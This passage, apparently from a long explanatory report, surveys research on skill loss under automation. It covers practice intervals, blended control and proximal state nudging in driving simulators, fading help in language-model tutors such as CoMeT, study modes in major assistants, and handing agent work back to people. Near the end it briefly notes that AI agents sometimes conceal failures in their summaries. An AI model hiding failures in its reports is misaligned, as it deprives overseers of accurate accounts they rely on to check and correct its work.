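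A quota may work better if it requires a certain amount of time or number of tasks without AI, rather than limiting requests for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people learning logic puzzles, those who spent a larger share of their time solving puzzles without AI gained more unaided skill. The number of times they asked the AI for help did not explain the gains. But people who spent more time working alone may have differed in other ways, and the two measures predicted final performance about equally well.

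### When a better checker leaves less skill

Organizations can let their staff lose skills even when they plan ahead. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The organization knows that skills fade and that the checker will sometimes fail. It pays the full cost of missed errors and chooses how much practice and training to fund.

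In the model, a better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled people to catch while it is working. Practice becomes less worthwhile, so the organization pays for less of it. These are the results for three checkers that differ only in how informative they are:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the checker | Detected when the checker first fails | Detected ten periods later |
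|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over time, the organization with the best checker misses fewer errors than the one with the worst (8.8% compared with 15.0%), and its expected costs are lower. But it is badly prepared for the first days or weeks of a checker failure. If a single missed error during that time could be catastrophic, the organization needs a minimum standard for unaided detection as well as a low average cost. In the model, requiring staff to be able to detect at least half of all errors without the checker adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two.

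Retraining people after the checker fails may be too slow. Gan and Gan give an example in which a job requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at 1 or above, they have to start at 1/0.9³, or 1.372. They could start lower if the manual work kept them in practice or if qualified help arrived sooner.

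If each period is a month, a 10% loss per period would halve a skill in about six and a half months, close to the meta-analysis's average for accuracy. But Gan and Gan chose the 10% figure for convenience, and the detection rates in the table come from a simulation. Their model, like Huang and Vishnoi's, is uncalibrated. It also assumes that a better checker makes human skill less useful, but some tools may make an expert's judgment more valuable.

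### Choosing a first schedule and revising it

Some regulators already set minimum amounts of practice. Gan and Gan describe US rules that require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and an airline pilot to make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days. Reactor operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume. These rules are easy to check, but an operator can meet the requirement with seven quiet shifts and never practise an emergency shutdown.

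Since nobody has established the right interval for most jobs, a designer has to start with a reasonable guess and use test results to improve it:

1. **Set the minimum first.** Decide how well people must do the task without the machine, and write this down before buying a better machine makes it tempting to lower the standard. If replacements or retraining would take weeks to arrive, set the minimum higher to allow for the skill people will lose in the meantime.
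2. **Train people well past the minimum.** Someone who barely passes at the end of training may fall below the standard before the first refresher.
3. **Start with a short interval.** A month is a sensible first guess for procedures and diagnosis, and two months for steering and similar skills. If one session covers several skills, use the interval for the one that fades fastest.
4. **Test people when they arrive.** Practice can hide how much someone had forgotten, so the score that matters for the schedule is the one from before the session's practice begins.
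5. **Practise with feedback.** Continue until people are back to the level they reached in training, and record how long this takes.
6. **Change the interval gradually.** Lengthen it if scores on arrival stay comfortably above the minimum for two sessions in a row. Shorten it if they come close to the minimum.

Suppose a team must be able to find 80% of the faults in a set of test cases without its automated checker, and averages 95% after training. With these made-up results, the designer would settle on an interval of two months:

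| Interval | Average scores on arrival, two sessions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 92%, 93% | Try two months |
| Two months | 88%, 89% | Try three months |
| Three months | 81%, 79% | Return to two months |

An average can hide one person who scores 60%, so anyone below the minimum should get extra practice straight away. People may also do better at later sessions because they have had more practice. A large team can allow for this by randomly assigning half its members to the longer interval and comparing the two halves over the same months.

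A schedule that works now may stop working as the machine improves, because people may delegate more of their ordinary work and lose the practice they were getting outside the schedule. The designer should therefore return to a shorter interval after a major upgrade, or when records show that people are delegating a larger share of their work, and lengthen it again only if the scores do not fall.

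Scores on arrival can also stay low however short the interval is, as they did for Volz's manual group. If people do well by the end of each session but have lost the skill by the next, they probably need more initial training. If they still do badly at the end, they need better teaching or feedback, and more of the same practice is unlikely to help.

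## Reducing help while keeping performance safe

A novice who practises a real task without help will make mistakes. Leaving the machine on to correct them is safer, but the novice may never notice them. For example, if a driver turns the wheel too little and the car corrects the steering, the driver may reasonably think they turned it enough.

People do misjudge their own part in this way. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square by pressing two keys. In half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly the right way, the computer ignored any key press that would turn it away from the square. The computer ignored about 42% of all key presses in those trials, yet the students felt more in control than when it carried out every one, and only one student noticed.

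The students felt more in control than usual when the dot took 0.4 or 0.7 seconds to respond, but not when it took 0.1 seconds. At 0.1 seconds they still felt no less in control than usual, although the computer ignored nearly a third of their key presses. The experiment didn't measure learning, so it shows that correction can go unnoticed but not that it slows learning.

### Blended control

In *blended control*, the system mixes the learner's action with the action of an expert, usually a program that can already do the task. The weight a sets how much the expert contributes:

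```
Action carried out = a × (expert's action) + (1 − a) × (learner's action)
```

Suppose a bend needs 30 degrees of steering and the learner gives 10. If the expert's weight, a, is 0.8, the car steers 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 degrees and gets round almost perfectly. If the learner gives 20 degrees on the next lap, the car steers 28. The learner has halved their error, but the car has hardly changed course, so they get little sign that they did better. When actions can't be averaged, such as firing an engine or not, the system can take the expert's action with probability a and the learner's the rest of the time.

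The weight can differ from one control to another. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) taught novices to drive a simulated racetrack using steering, throttle and brake. They set the weight a to 0 for the control being practised and kept it at 0.8 for the other two. A driver working on the throttle controlled it alone, while the program did most of the steering and braking.

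Thirty people practised for five minutes, either with this help or alone. Those who had help then improved their unassisted lap times by 29 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for those who practised alone. The helped drivers also drove more smoothly and strayed out of their lane less. The researchers had told them which control to work on, and that advice may have been useful by itself.

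One driver who practised steering this way found it difficult and didn't feel they were improving at the time, but was sure afterwards that their steering had improved. Another had found it hard to tell how to improve when the program helped with everything.

When a car went too far off the track, the program gave the driver full control. This is harmless in a simulator, but it would be dangerous on a real road because the driver would have to take full control when the car was already off course.

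### Overriding only large errors

Blended control reduces every error by the same proportion, however serious the error is. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020), Bragg and Brunskill proposed help meant to keep performance high while letting people learn a task or stay in practice. Their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, does not correct small errors.

In *Proximal State Nudging*, the version that Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built for comparison gives each possible action a value, which is the total reward to expect if the learner takes that action and an expert does everything afterwards. When the learner's action is worth much less than the best one, the system may take the best one instead, and it is more likely to do so when the gap is bigger.

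For example, suppose the best action is worth 200 points, the threshold is a gap of 20, and the chance of an override is the gap divided by 100:

| Value of the learner's action | Gap | Chance of an override |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 10 | None |
| 150 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% |

The learner sees the full effect of an action worth 190 points, which blended control would have partly hidden. But half the time the system doesn't override an error worth 50 points, so a designer should ensure that it always overrides errors nobody could recover from.

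Small errors can also add up. A learner who loses 15 points at each of ten steps loses 150 in total without reaching the threshold at any step. A limit on the total loss would catch this.

The override can still mislead the learner if it happens silently, as it did for the students steering the dot. A driver might need only a buzz in the steering wheel to know that the system made the last correction.

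### Choosing what the learner faces

A driver who always takes a bend on the ideal line gets no practice at recovering from a wide one. Proximal State Nudging, the method Srivastava and colleagues designed, therefore tries to influence which situations the learner gets into, as well as how much help they get there. It has three parts:

1. **Estimate how much help matters.** Using records of people doing the task with and without help, the program predicts how well things will go from each situation in both cases. It scales the difference to a number between 0 and 1, called the situation's *learnability*.
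2. **Reduce help where it matters most.** The program multiplies a by (1 − learnability).
3. **Steer towards those situations.** The program looks a few steps ahead along several possible paths and scores each one for both learnability and reward. It takes the first step of the best path, then plans again.

In the steering example, a is 0.8. If the bend has a learnability of 0.5, the expert's weight falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The learner who gives 10 degrees when the bend needs 30 now gets 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 degrees. The car runs wide, and the learner can see that they steered too little:

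| Learnability | Expert's weight | Steering the car gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 26° |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 18° |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 11.6° |

This part of the method makes practice less safe, because it removes help exactly where help improves the result most. The path scores are supposed to compensate. Srivastava and colleagues gave learnability and reward equal weight, so, with made-up numbers, the program would compare three paths like this:

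| Path | Learnability | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal line | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Slightly wide | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Close to the barrier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The program would choose the slightly wide path. But if the reward counted only speed, the path close to the barrier might earn 0.5 instead of 0.1. It would then score 0.70, and the program would choose it. A designer who can't accept a crash needs to rule out dangerous paths before scoring the rest.

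The idea behind learnability comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. Very easy situations and hopeless ones both get a low learnability score because help makes little difference to how well people do.

The estimate's weakness is that it measures how much the machine improves the result, not how much the person would learn. At a weight of 0.8, a program can get a car round a bend that the driver has no idea how to take, and the bend will look highly learnable. Some evidence suggests the estimate is still useful. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, a professional racing coach watched videos of novices and ranked the controls each should work on. For the ten people who had received strong help, a similar estimate agreed with the coach more than 90% of the time. This is a reasonable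 check, though the coach could be wrong too.

The formula also does not fade help in the usual sense. When a driver can take a bend as well alone as with help, the bend's learnability drops towards 0 and the expert's weight rises back towards 0.8. If the driver's skill later slips, help makes a difference again and the weight falls. This might suit an operator who needs to keep a skill, as a gradual version of handing back a whole task. A learner meant to become independent would also need a rule that lowers *a* as their unassisted performance improves.

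### Tests on simulated learners and real drivers

Srivastava and colleagues first tried the method on programs learning by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. After 300 attempts, those trained with nudging landed unassisted more often than those trained with Bragg and Brunskill's rule, with blended control or with no help at all. During assisted practice, they did about as well as those trained with Bragg and Brunskill's rule. The assisting program updated its learnability estimates every 30 attempts.

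The researchers then ran two studies with people in a driving simulator, one on racing and one on parallel parking. Each had 30 participants, divided equally between nudging, blended control (a = 0.8) and practising alone. Racing participants drove two unassisted laps, two practice laps and two more unassisted laps. Parking participants made two unassisted attempts, four practice attempts and four final unassisted attempts, two of them from an unfamiliar starting angle.

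| | Racing | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted gains, nudging against blended control | About 5 times the improvement in lap time | Over 7 times the improvement from the unfamiliar angle |
| Unassisted gains, nudging against practising alone | Smoother and closer to an expert's driving, but less improvement in lap time | More improvement in time and collisions, mainly from the unfamiliar angle |
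| Collisions during practice with nudging | Fewer than half as many as when practising alone | Fewer than 60% as many as when practising alone, but more than with blended control |

Nudging therefore gave people much of the safety of blended control while interfering less with their learning. The large multiples make this result look more certain than it is, because dividing by a very small improvement gives a large, unstable number. Blended control at 0.8 is also a weak baseline, since the learner supplies only a fifth of each action. A group with a fixed weight of 0.4 would have been a stronger one and helped to show whether people benefited from the nudging or just from having more control.

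Lap time is an exception, because practising alone was the best way to learn to drive a faster lap. The researchers suggest that people practising alone concentrated on speed and neglected other parts of good driving. That may be true, but the instructions were to finish the lap as quickly as possible. Measuring similarity to an expert's driving also favours a method that steers people along paths taken from expert drivers. Someone who only wants a faster lap in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, should probably practise alone, but in a real car, halving the number of collisions would easily justify slower progress.

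In the earlier experiment on the same track, by contrast, lap times improved more with help than without it. People had five minutes of practice and complete control of one input, which may be a better way to teach speed. But with groups this small, either result could be partly due to chance.

With ten people in each condition, a few naturally quick learners could change an average considerably. Participants practiced for only two laps or four parking attempts, and they took the final tests in the same session. A method that looks better after two laps may lose its advantage after twenty, or by the following week, and Srivastava and colleagues call for longer studies of retention. Although the paper's subtitle refers to reducing "skill atrophy", the participants were learning something new and had little skill to lose.

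The human studies also did not update learnability during the hour. The researchers estimated it beforehand from other novices, so the program did not respond when a particular driver mastered a bend. The studies did not test Bragg and Brunskill's rule on people either, because the researchers had no practical way to calculate the value of every action in these tasks.

### What the method needs

Proximal State Nudging needs an expert policy, a program that can choose a good action in any situation the learner may reach. For racing, the researchers built one from recordings of human experts and a route planner. The method also needs a measurable reward, such as lap time, and enough records to compare results with and without help. Estimating learnability for the parking task took 272 attempts by 17 novices.

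Much office work lacks at least one of these. A manager deciding whom to hire has no program that can reliably identify the best candidate, and may wait a year to find out whether the choice was good. A lawyer may never learn whether a contract clause prevented a dispute. If the only available score is a supervisor's opinion of the result, the system will steer people towards whatever the supervisor likes.

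Even with a good score, blending is a problem for tasks like writing an email, because aach person's draft and a machine's can't be averaged 20/80 the way two steering angles can. Srivastava and colleagues suggest programming as a possible extension, since an assistant could supply a whole function, a single line or a few characters. Automated tests could provide the reward, though code can pass its tests and still be hard for the next person to change.

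Overriding only large errors is easier to apply to other work, at least where the system can recognise an error and estimate how serious it is. Accounting software could let a trainee put a £20 train fare in the wrong category and find the mistake when the accounts don't balance. It could still block a £50,000 payment to the wrong supplier and explain why.

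## Fading help from a language-model tutor or assistant

Software that leaves one line of an equation blank can compare what the learner types with a stored answer. Fading help is usually harder for a tutor built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model can do the whole task, so the learner can always ask it for a finished answer. The learner can also reply with anything, including a pasted program, "ok" or a question about something else. Even a serious reply may be only partly right, or right about a different part of the problem.

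This makes contingent help difficult, because the tutor has to detect a success before it can reduce its help. Mastery estimates have the same problem, because they need a series of right and wrong answers, which a conversation may not supply.

Without teaching instructions, language models tend to give a lot of help. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined an introductory AI course whose students used a model with no such instructions, and found that the model rarely gave low levels of help.

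### Help fixed in advance

Most developers tell the model what to withhold. A coding tutor might explain concepts but never write code, or it might only ask questions. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore et al., 2026) cites a study that gives a good reason to withhold some help. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse once they no longer had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this problem.

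But a fixed restriction treats every learner alike. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares six earlier designs, none of which gives more help after a failure or less after a success. One releases the answer when students show that they understand, but never goes back to withholding answers. The paper mentions only one language-model tutor that adjusts its help in both directions within a conversation, by scoring each thing the learner writes against a rubric.

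The easiest way to make a tutor adapt is to ask for it in the prompt. Ahtisham and colleagues took 150 moments when chemistry students were stuck and replayed them through three versions of a tutor. The plain version gave the answer directly about half the time. A second version, told not to give the answer directly, asked a follow-up question every time. The third had detailed teaching instructions, and its responses varied with the situation.

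The researchers then studied 1,260 real sessions with the third version. It was prompted to give "increasingly specific, targeted hints" after errors, but it still mainly asked questions. These helped most when a student first got stuck and less with every further turn. After one of the tutor's scripted questions had failed, students recovered 28.1% of the time if the tutor repeated it and 39.8% of the time if it addressed their error instead. Students who left early had often discussed the same concepts repeatedly without ever reaching a calculation.

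These are correlations, and the tutor may have addressed errors mainly when they were easy to fix. Still, a designer who relies on a line in the prompt should check real conversations to see whether the help changes.

Giving more help after a failure seems worthwhile. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a tutor that stepped in after each error and questioned students until they reached the correct answer improved learning of the practised skills. Written explanations of the errors did not reliably improve learning more than showing the correct answer. Students with the tutor spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for some of the gain, but they were also less frustrated.

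### How CoMeT raises and lowers its help

Hou and colleagues built CoMeT, a programming tutor that gives the learner a chat window, a sketchpad for plans, and a code editor that stays locked until there is a plan.

The design separates the work the tutor does from the decisions it leaves to the learner, which a restriction usually treats as one. One CoMeT task is to write a program that calculates bus fares. Children and seniors pay $0.60 and everyone else pays $1.40, plus $0.30 at peak times (before 9am and from 5pm onwards). A tutor could write every line of this program and still make the learner decide whether a passenger who boards at exactly 9:00 pays the peak charge, or it could refuse to write any code but answer that question in passing.

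Hou and colleagues distinguish the work the system does, which they call the *cognitive load the system carries*, from the deciding the learner does, which they call the *metacognitive demand*. They want the system to do more or less of the work depending on what the learner needs, while the demand on the learner stays roughly constant. CoMeT may therefore write the whole program, but it has to ask the learner about the decisions first.

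The researchers listed these decisions for each task in advance and called them *decision points*. When a learner gets stuck on one, or asks the tutor to write the code before settling it, the tutor starts up a ladder of three asks and a concession. The wording of the examples here is made up:

| Step | What the tutor does | The 9:00 passenger |
|---|---|---|
| First ask | Names the decision and points to where the answer is | Asks what the plan charges at exactly 9:00 and mentions the rule about peak travel |
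| Second ask | Repeats the question with a specific hint | Draws attention to the word "before" in "before 9am" |
| Third ask | Works through a similar case | Explains that a museum with free entry before noon charges a visitor who arrives at 12:00, then returns to the bus |
| Concession | Makes this one decision, explains it and builds with it | Treats 9:00 as off-peak and writes the code |

Suppose a learner's plan adds the surcharge "up to 9" and she asks the tutor to write the program. The tutor first asks her about 9:00. She tells it to just write the program, so it moves to the second ask and points out the word "before". She doesn't answer, but she changes her plan to "before 9". This is *take-up*, a learner's use of the help just given, and the tutor responds by returning to the bottom of the ladder.

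The next decision is who pays the surcharge, and the tutor again starts with the first ask. When the learner wants to know how to read a number in Python, the tutor tells her, and her question doesn't count towards the three asks because it isn't one of the decisions. After three asks she has made no progress on the surcharge, so the tutor decides that only adults pay it, explains why, writes that part and won't ask her about this decision again.

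Wood's rule lowers help by one level after a success, whereas CoMeT drops to the lightest ask. CoMeT counts requests for help and requests for code together, so a learner can't reset the count by rephrasing a request. Hou and colleagues write that the tutor also returns to the first ask after conceding a decision, but their pseudocode doesn't reset the count. A tutor built from the pseudocode would therefore give away the next decision too, unless the learner took something up first.

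### Three tutors and 131 learners

To test the design, Hou and colleagues had 131 adults write three short Python programs, using a different tutor for each. Most were in their early twenties, and more than half had less than a year of Python experience. The contingent tutor used the ladder. The answering tutor answered questions and wrote code whenever asked. The question-only tutor kept asking questions and gave direct help only if the learner said they were giving up or had been through a set number of rounds. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

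| | Contingent | Answering | Question-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (1–5) | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Frustration (1–5) | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Messages from the learner per session | 16.8 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked for code | 50.4% | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put work in the learner's workspace | 48.1% | 23.7% | 9.2% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 25.3 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
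| Sessions in which the tutor surrendered the full answer | 6.1% | 59.5% | 16.0% |

People reported about as much effort with the contingent tutor as with the question-only tutor, and significantly more than with the answering tutor, even though the contingent tutor wrote the most code. This supports the main idea that a tutor can do a lot of the work without making the task feel effortless. People were less frustrated with the contingent tutor than with the question-only tutor, but when they had to name the most frustrating of the three, those two tutors got 40 votes each.

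The figures on surrendered answers don't measure the same thing for each tutor. For the answering tutor, they count sessions in which it produced a complete program. For the other two, they count sessions in which the tutor gave the answer because the learner had given up or used all the allowed rounds. The contingent tutor wrote an average of 0.89 complete programs per session in the chat, slightly more than the answering tutor's 0.84. Few learners got the answer by giving up, as the 6.1% shows, but many others got a program after working through the decisions.

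The contingent tutor put work in the workspace twice as often as the answering tutor, partly because the answering tutor often left its programs in the chat.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fading. Unlike the question-only tutor, the contingent tutor offered hints, gave away single decisions and wrote code, and it also returned to its first level of help. Any of these differences might have reduced frustration. A fairer test of fading would add a tutor that increased its help in the same steps but never reduced it.

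The study also didn't measure retention. Participants used all three tutors in one sitting and took no later test without them. The analysis included only people who finished all three tasks, so it left out most of those who quit, perhaps including some of the most frustrated. The higher effort is promising, but it isn't yet evidence of learning. Hou and colleagues propose running CoMeT through a whole course, with a delayed test and some unfamiliar problems.

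### Detecting take-up in text

CoMeT looks for take-up in three stages. It first searches the learner's messages and work for patterns that the researchers wrote for each decision. If these are inconclusive, the language model judges in one word whether the learner has resolved the difficulty. If that judgement is unclear too, a long enough reply counts as take-up, on the theory that someone who writes a lot is probably engaged.

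The tutor returned to its first request 551 times, and the researchers classified what the learner had done just before in 515 of those cases. In 282, the learner had answered the tutor's question. In most of the others, the learner had pasted in a plan or program. A tutor that waited for a correct answer would have missed many learners who had fixed the problem without discussing it.

Hou and colleagues then checked whether each reduction in help had held. If the tutor later had to make a decision that was still open when it faded, they counted this as a failure:

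| What the learner had just done | Open decisions | Share the tutor later had to make |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the decision | 669 | 30.3% |
| Pasted a plan or program | 332 | 25.9% |
| Said they were fine | 49 | 20.4% |
| Asked the tutor to write the code | 86 | 33.7% |
| Wrote about a different decision | 20 | 65.0% |
| Wrote about the interface | 51 | 54.9% |

Full explanations did no better than brief replies. Whether the learner addressed the decision the tutor had asked about mattered more. The researchers also grouped the replies by this alone and found that the tutor later made 28.8% of the open decisions after replies that addressed the right decision and 40.3% after replies that didn't, with a 95% interval for the difference of 2 to 22 percentage points.

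Their explanation is that the learner learns mostly from the tutor's question, because it names the decision and points to the answer. The reply mainly shows whether she understood the question. If the tutor asks about 9:00 and she replies "changed it to before 9", she understood. If she replies with three careful paragraphs about the discount for card holders, she didn't, and a rule based on reply length would reduce her help when she still needs it.

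This makes sense, but the evidence is weaker than the contrast between 20% and 65% suggests. The 65% comes from only 20 open decisions. The measure also shows only whether the tutor later had to step in, so a learner who says "I'm fine" and stops engaging may do well on it without having understood. And CoMeT did not use the subject of the reply to decide when to fade, so Hou and colleagues have yet to test the rule they recommend.

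A language model seems able to check the subject of a reply. Ahtisham and colleagues had one label their chemistry conversations, and its judgement of whether an answer was completely correct agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But their tutor had four scripted questions with model answers, and CoMeT had a list of decisions for each task. A general assistant helping someone with a tax appeal or a wedding speech has neither. It would first have to work out which decisions matter, and a mistake there would undermine the checks that follow.

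### Who should control the help

A well-designed ladder of help is useless if the learner can click past it. In a 12-week experiment with chess-club members, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied what happens when people can skip the ladder. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that there were 216 players.

*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a page on Poulidis's website, describes an experiment in which everyone practised against a computer on the same app. At critical points, the app alerted them that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the move or showed them what they had missed. Only one group also had a button that revealed the best move on demand.

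Players without the AI help button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained weeks after training ended. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis writes that requests for help rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last. More motivated players lost less from having the button, but more skilled players did not.

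The players knew they were overusing the tip button. Glessmer notes that when the researchers asked players who had the button what they would choose for future training, the most popular option, chosen by 40%, was no tips at all.

This is strong evidence against putting an answer button next to practice problems. It is weaker evidence against user control in general, because the button both let players decide when to get help and gave them more complete help than the other group ever got before a move. A group that could ask for the alerts, but not for the moves, would have separated these two effects. Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games, so some of the gap may come from less practice. The help came from a chess engine and didn't fade in either group. Both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part, but those members may have been less keen to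 begin with.

Many students also switch off restrictions when they can. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave 885 programming students a chatbot that explained concepts but would not write code, along with a "See Solution" button that removed the restriction. Half pressed it on at least one of three problems. The 14% who pressed it on all three averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 for the rest.

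This result is easy to overinterpret. The course had told students they were welcome to use the button, the exercise was worth very little, and some students pressed it out of curiosity. Weaker students may also have needed the solution more. Use ranged from 17% on one problem to 39% on another, which suggests many students chose when to look.

There is a good case for letting users decide. They have information the software lacks, such as whether the work is due in an hour or whether they want to learn the skill. A translator who asks for help with a spreadsheet may not need a lesson in formulas. Kapoor and colleagues also worry that students who find a restricted tutor too strict will go to an unrestricted chatbot, where their teachers can't see what they are doing.

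Compulsory help can also do harm. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), 121 high-school physics students had to use a personalised recommendation system for five weeks. AI-generated hints raised low achievers' scores by 0.67 standard deviations. High achievers made no significant gains in physics, and their self-regulated learning (how well they managed their own studying) fell by 0.48 standard deviations.

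Some people also use help on demand sensibly. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, had 132 adults solve logic puzzles, some with a simulated AI that would reveal part of the answer. Afterwards, without the AI, light users did as well as matched people who had not used it. Heavy users placed fewer objects correctly than matched non-users (4.2 out of 6, against 5.0) and took about 50% longer. People chose how much to use the AI, so heavy users may have differed in ways the matching missed. On average, people with access to the more informative AI did about as well afterwards as those with no AI. But people could ask for help only once per puzzle, and asking carried a small points penalty.

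Reddig's algebra students did at least as well when they could add steps themselves as when the software decided. The students could ask for a more detailed breakdown, whereas the chess players could ask for the move itself. A sensible compromise is therefore to let learners ask freely for smaller steps or a hint, but make the finished answer harder to get.

A delay or limit on help might be enough. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or capping requests per session. These proposals are untested, but they still let students get some help.

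Another option is to let people restrict themselves in advance. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) uses an economic model to show how access to a tempting AI can leave a researcher worse off even if they never use it, because resisting it takes effort. If that is right, a learner might reasonably choose to lock the answers until the end of a session. This would respect the choice they made when they sat down to study, even if they change their mind when they get stuck.

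Users also don't always choose the right time to ask for help. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform and found that they were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after doing well than after doing badly. Feedback on successes was associated with worse play later, and feedback on failures with better play. A tutor could leave the choice to the user but offer help after a failure.

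### Study modes in the main assistants

The large AI companies now offer learning versions of their assistants. These mostly change how the assistant helps within a conversation, by asking questions and explaining in steps, but do little to reduce help from one session to the next.

ChatGPT's study mode can quiz users and check their understanding. With memory on, it may also use their goals, topics studied and preferred style of explanation. But OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a help page updated around October 2026, describes no running record of what a user can do unaided and no rule for withdrawing help as they improve. Users who find the lessons too basic have to ask for something harder. In its launch announcement, *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI said it was exploring progress tracking across conversations.

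Anyone using study mode voluntarily can switch it off by deleting a word from the message box. Parents can schedule hours when new chats on a teenager's linked account start in study mode, and some universities can require it. The parental schedule doesn't apply to existing conversations, so a teenager could presumably avoid study mode by going back to an old one.

Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* describes Claude's learning mode as a tutor that uses Socratic questioning to guide students to their own answers. The company first built it for universities and later opened it to everyone. Users can turn it off at any time, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*.

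Google's Gemini has come closest to keeping a record of the user's competence. Its Guided Learning mode adjusts to the user's level and tests them after explaining a concept (Google, *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*). The newer study notebooks also track progress between lessons. According to Walport's *5 ways to learn with study notebooks in the Gemini app* (2026), a notebook starts with a diagnostic quiz and divides the student's goal into more than 100 objectives. It labels each one a strength, a focus area or not started, and updates the labels after later quizzes.

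Gemini uses these labels to recommend the next lesson. Walport doesn't describe using them to reduce help, though they would be a natural starting point. The tutor could begin with a worked example in a focus area, and wait for the student to make an attempt before helping in an area of strength. It would need to record how much help the student had on each quiz, because nine correct answers with hints may show less skill than six without them.

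Google also reports a trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Using it for at least 12 hours over eight weeks gave a gain in mathematics equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 64th percentile. This is encouraging for AI tutoring, but the trial evaluated the mode as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the mode's help should fade.

### Fading over a whole course

A record of quiz results works best for subjects with right answers. Woollaston and colleagues suggest that an AI could provide a structure for the early paragraphs of a student's essay and leave the last ones to the student, reducing its prompts according to the student's speed and accuracy on past tasks. Speed is a poor guide because students can finish fastest by pasting in an essay, and accuracy is hard to define for essays. A teacher could avoid both problems by removing the structure on a fixed date, but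 some students would lose it too early.

Recent experiments have mostly compared kinds of help, so they leave open whether faded help works better than constant help. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026), robotics students at EPFL in Switzerland used one of two AI tutors in three lab sessions, then worked on a three-week team project with an unrestricted chatbot available. This design can test whether a tutor's influence lasts after the tutoring ends, but it can't isolate the effect of fading, because both groups lost the tutor at the same point and the chatbot that replaced it could give them more help.

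*LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes a simpler approach for workplace training. A learner practises with AI help, and once they start an independent attempt at a new task, the software limits the help they can request for that project. It doesn't estimate the learner's skill or try to detect take-up. The paper calls this a coarse withdrawal point, not a validated method of fading. Its tests check whether the right instructions reach the model, not whether anyone learns more.

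This may still be the most practical place for many employers to start, because it takes far less work than writing decision points for every task and produces an unassisted attempt that a supervisor can look at. A trainee who does badly can go back to practising with help, and one who does well can start the next project with less help.

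## Routing work from AI agents back to people

An AI agent is a program that does a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little direction along the way. Agents and similar tools already do much of the work in some offices. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites figures showing that AI writes about three-quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it.

A pilot who takes back the controls can look out of the window to see what is happening, but an engineer who takes over a half-finished job from a coding agent may find 30 changed files and a plan that the agent has revised twice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists what she would have had to follow to keep up, including the agent's written reasoning, tool choices and exchanges with other programs, all of which appear faster than people can review them. The agent's summary may not help,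 because agents sometimes conceal failures.

An AI agent's tasks also vary more than a pilot's. Watching gauges is much the same every time, so ten minutes of it is good practice for the next ten. A coding agent might fix a payment bug one day and move a database the next, and practicing one of those tasks may not make a person much better at the other.

Timing is also a problem. An autopilot can return control to the pilot at almost any point in a quiet cruise, but most points in an agent's task are bad times for someone unfamiliar with it to take over. Agents do pause to ask for permission, but they ask so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve.

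Good times to return work to a person are before the agent starts, after it finishes a self-contained part, and after it finishes the whole task but before anyone sees the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that agents save their progress in a standard format so that another agent can take over. A person could use the same record if it also explained what the agent had tried and why.

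### Giving people work the agent could do

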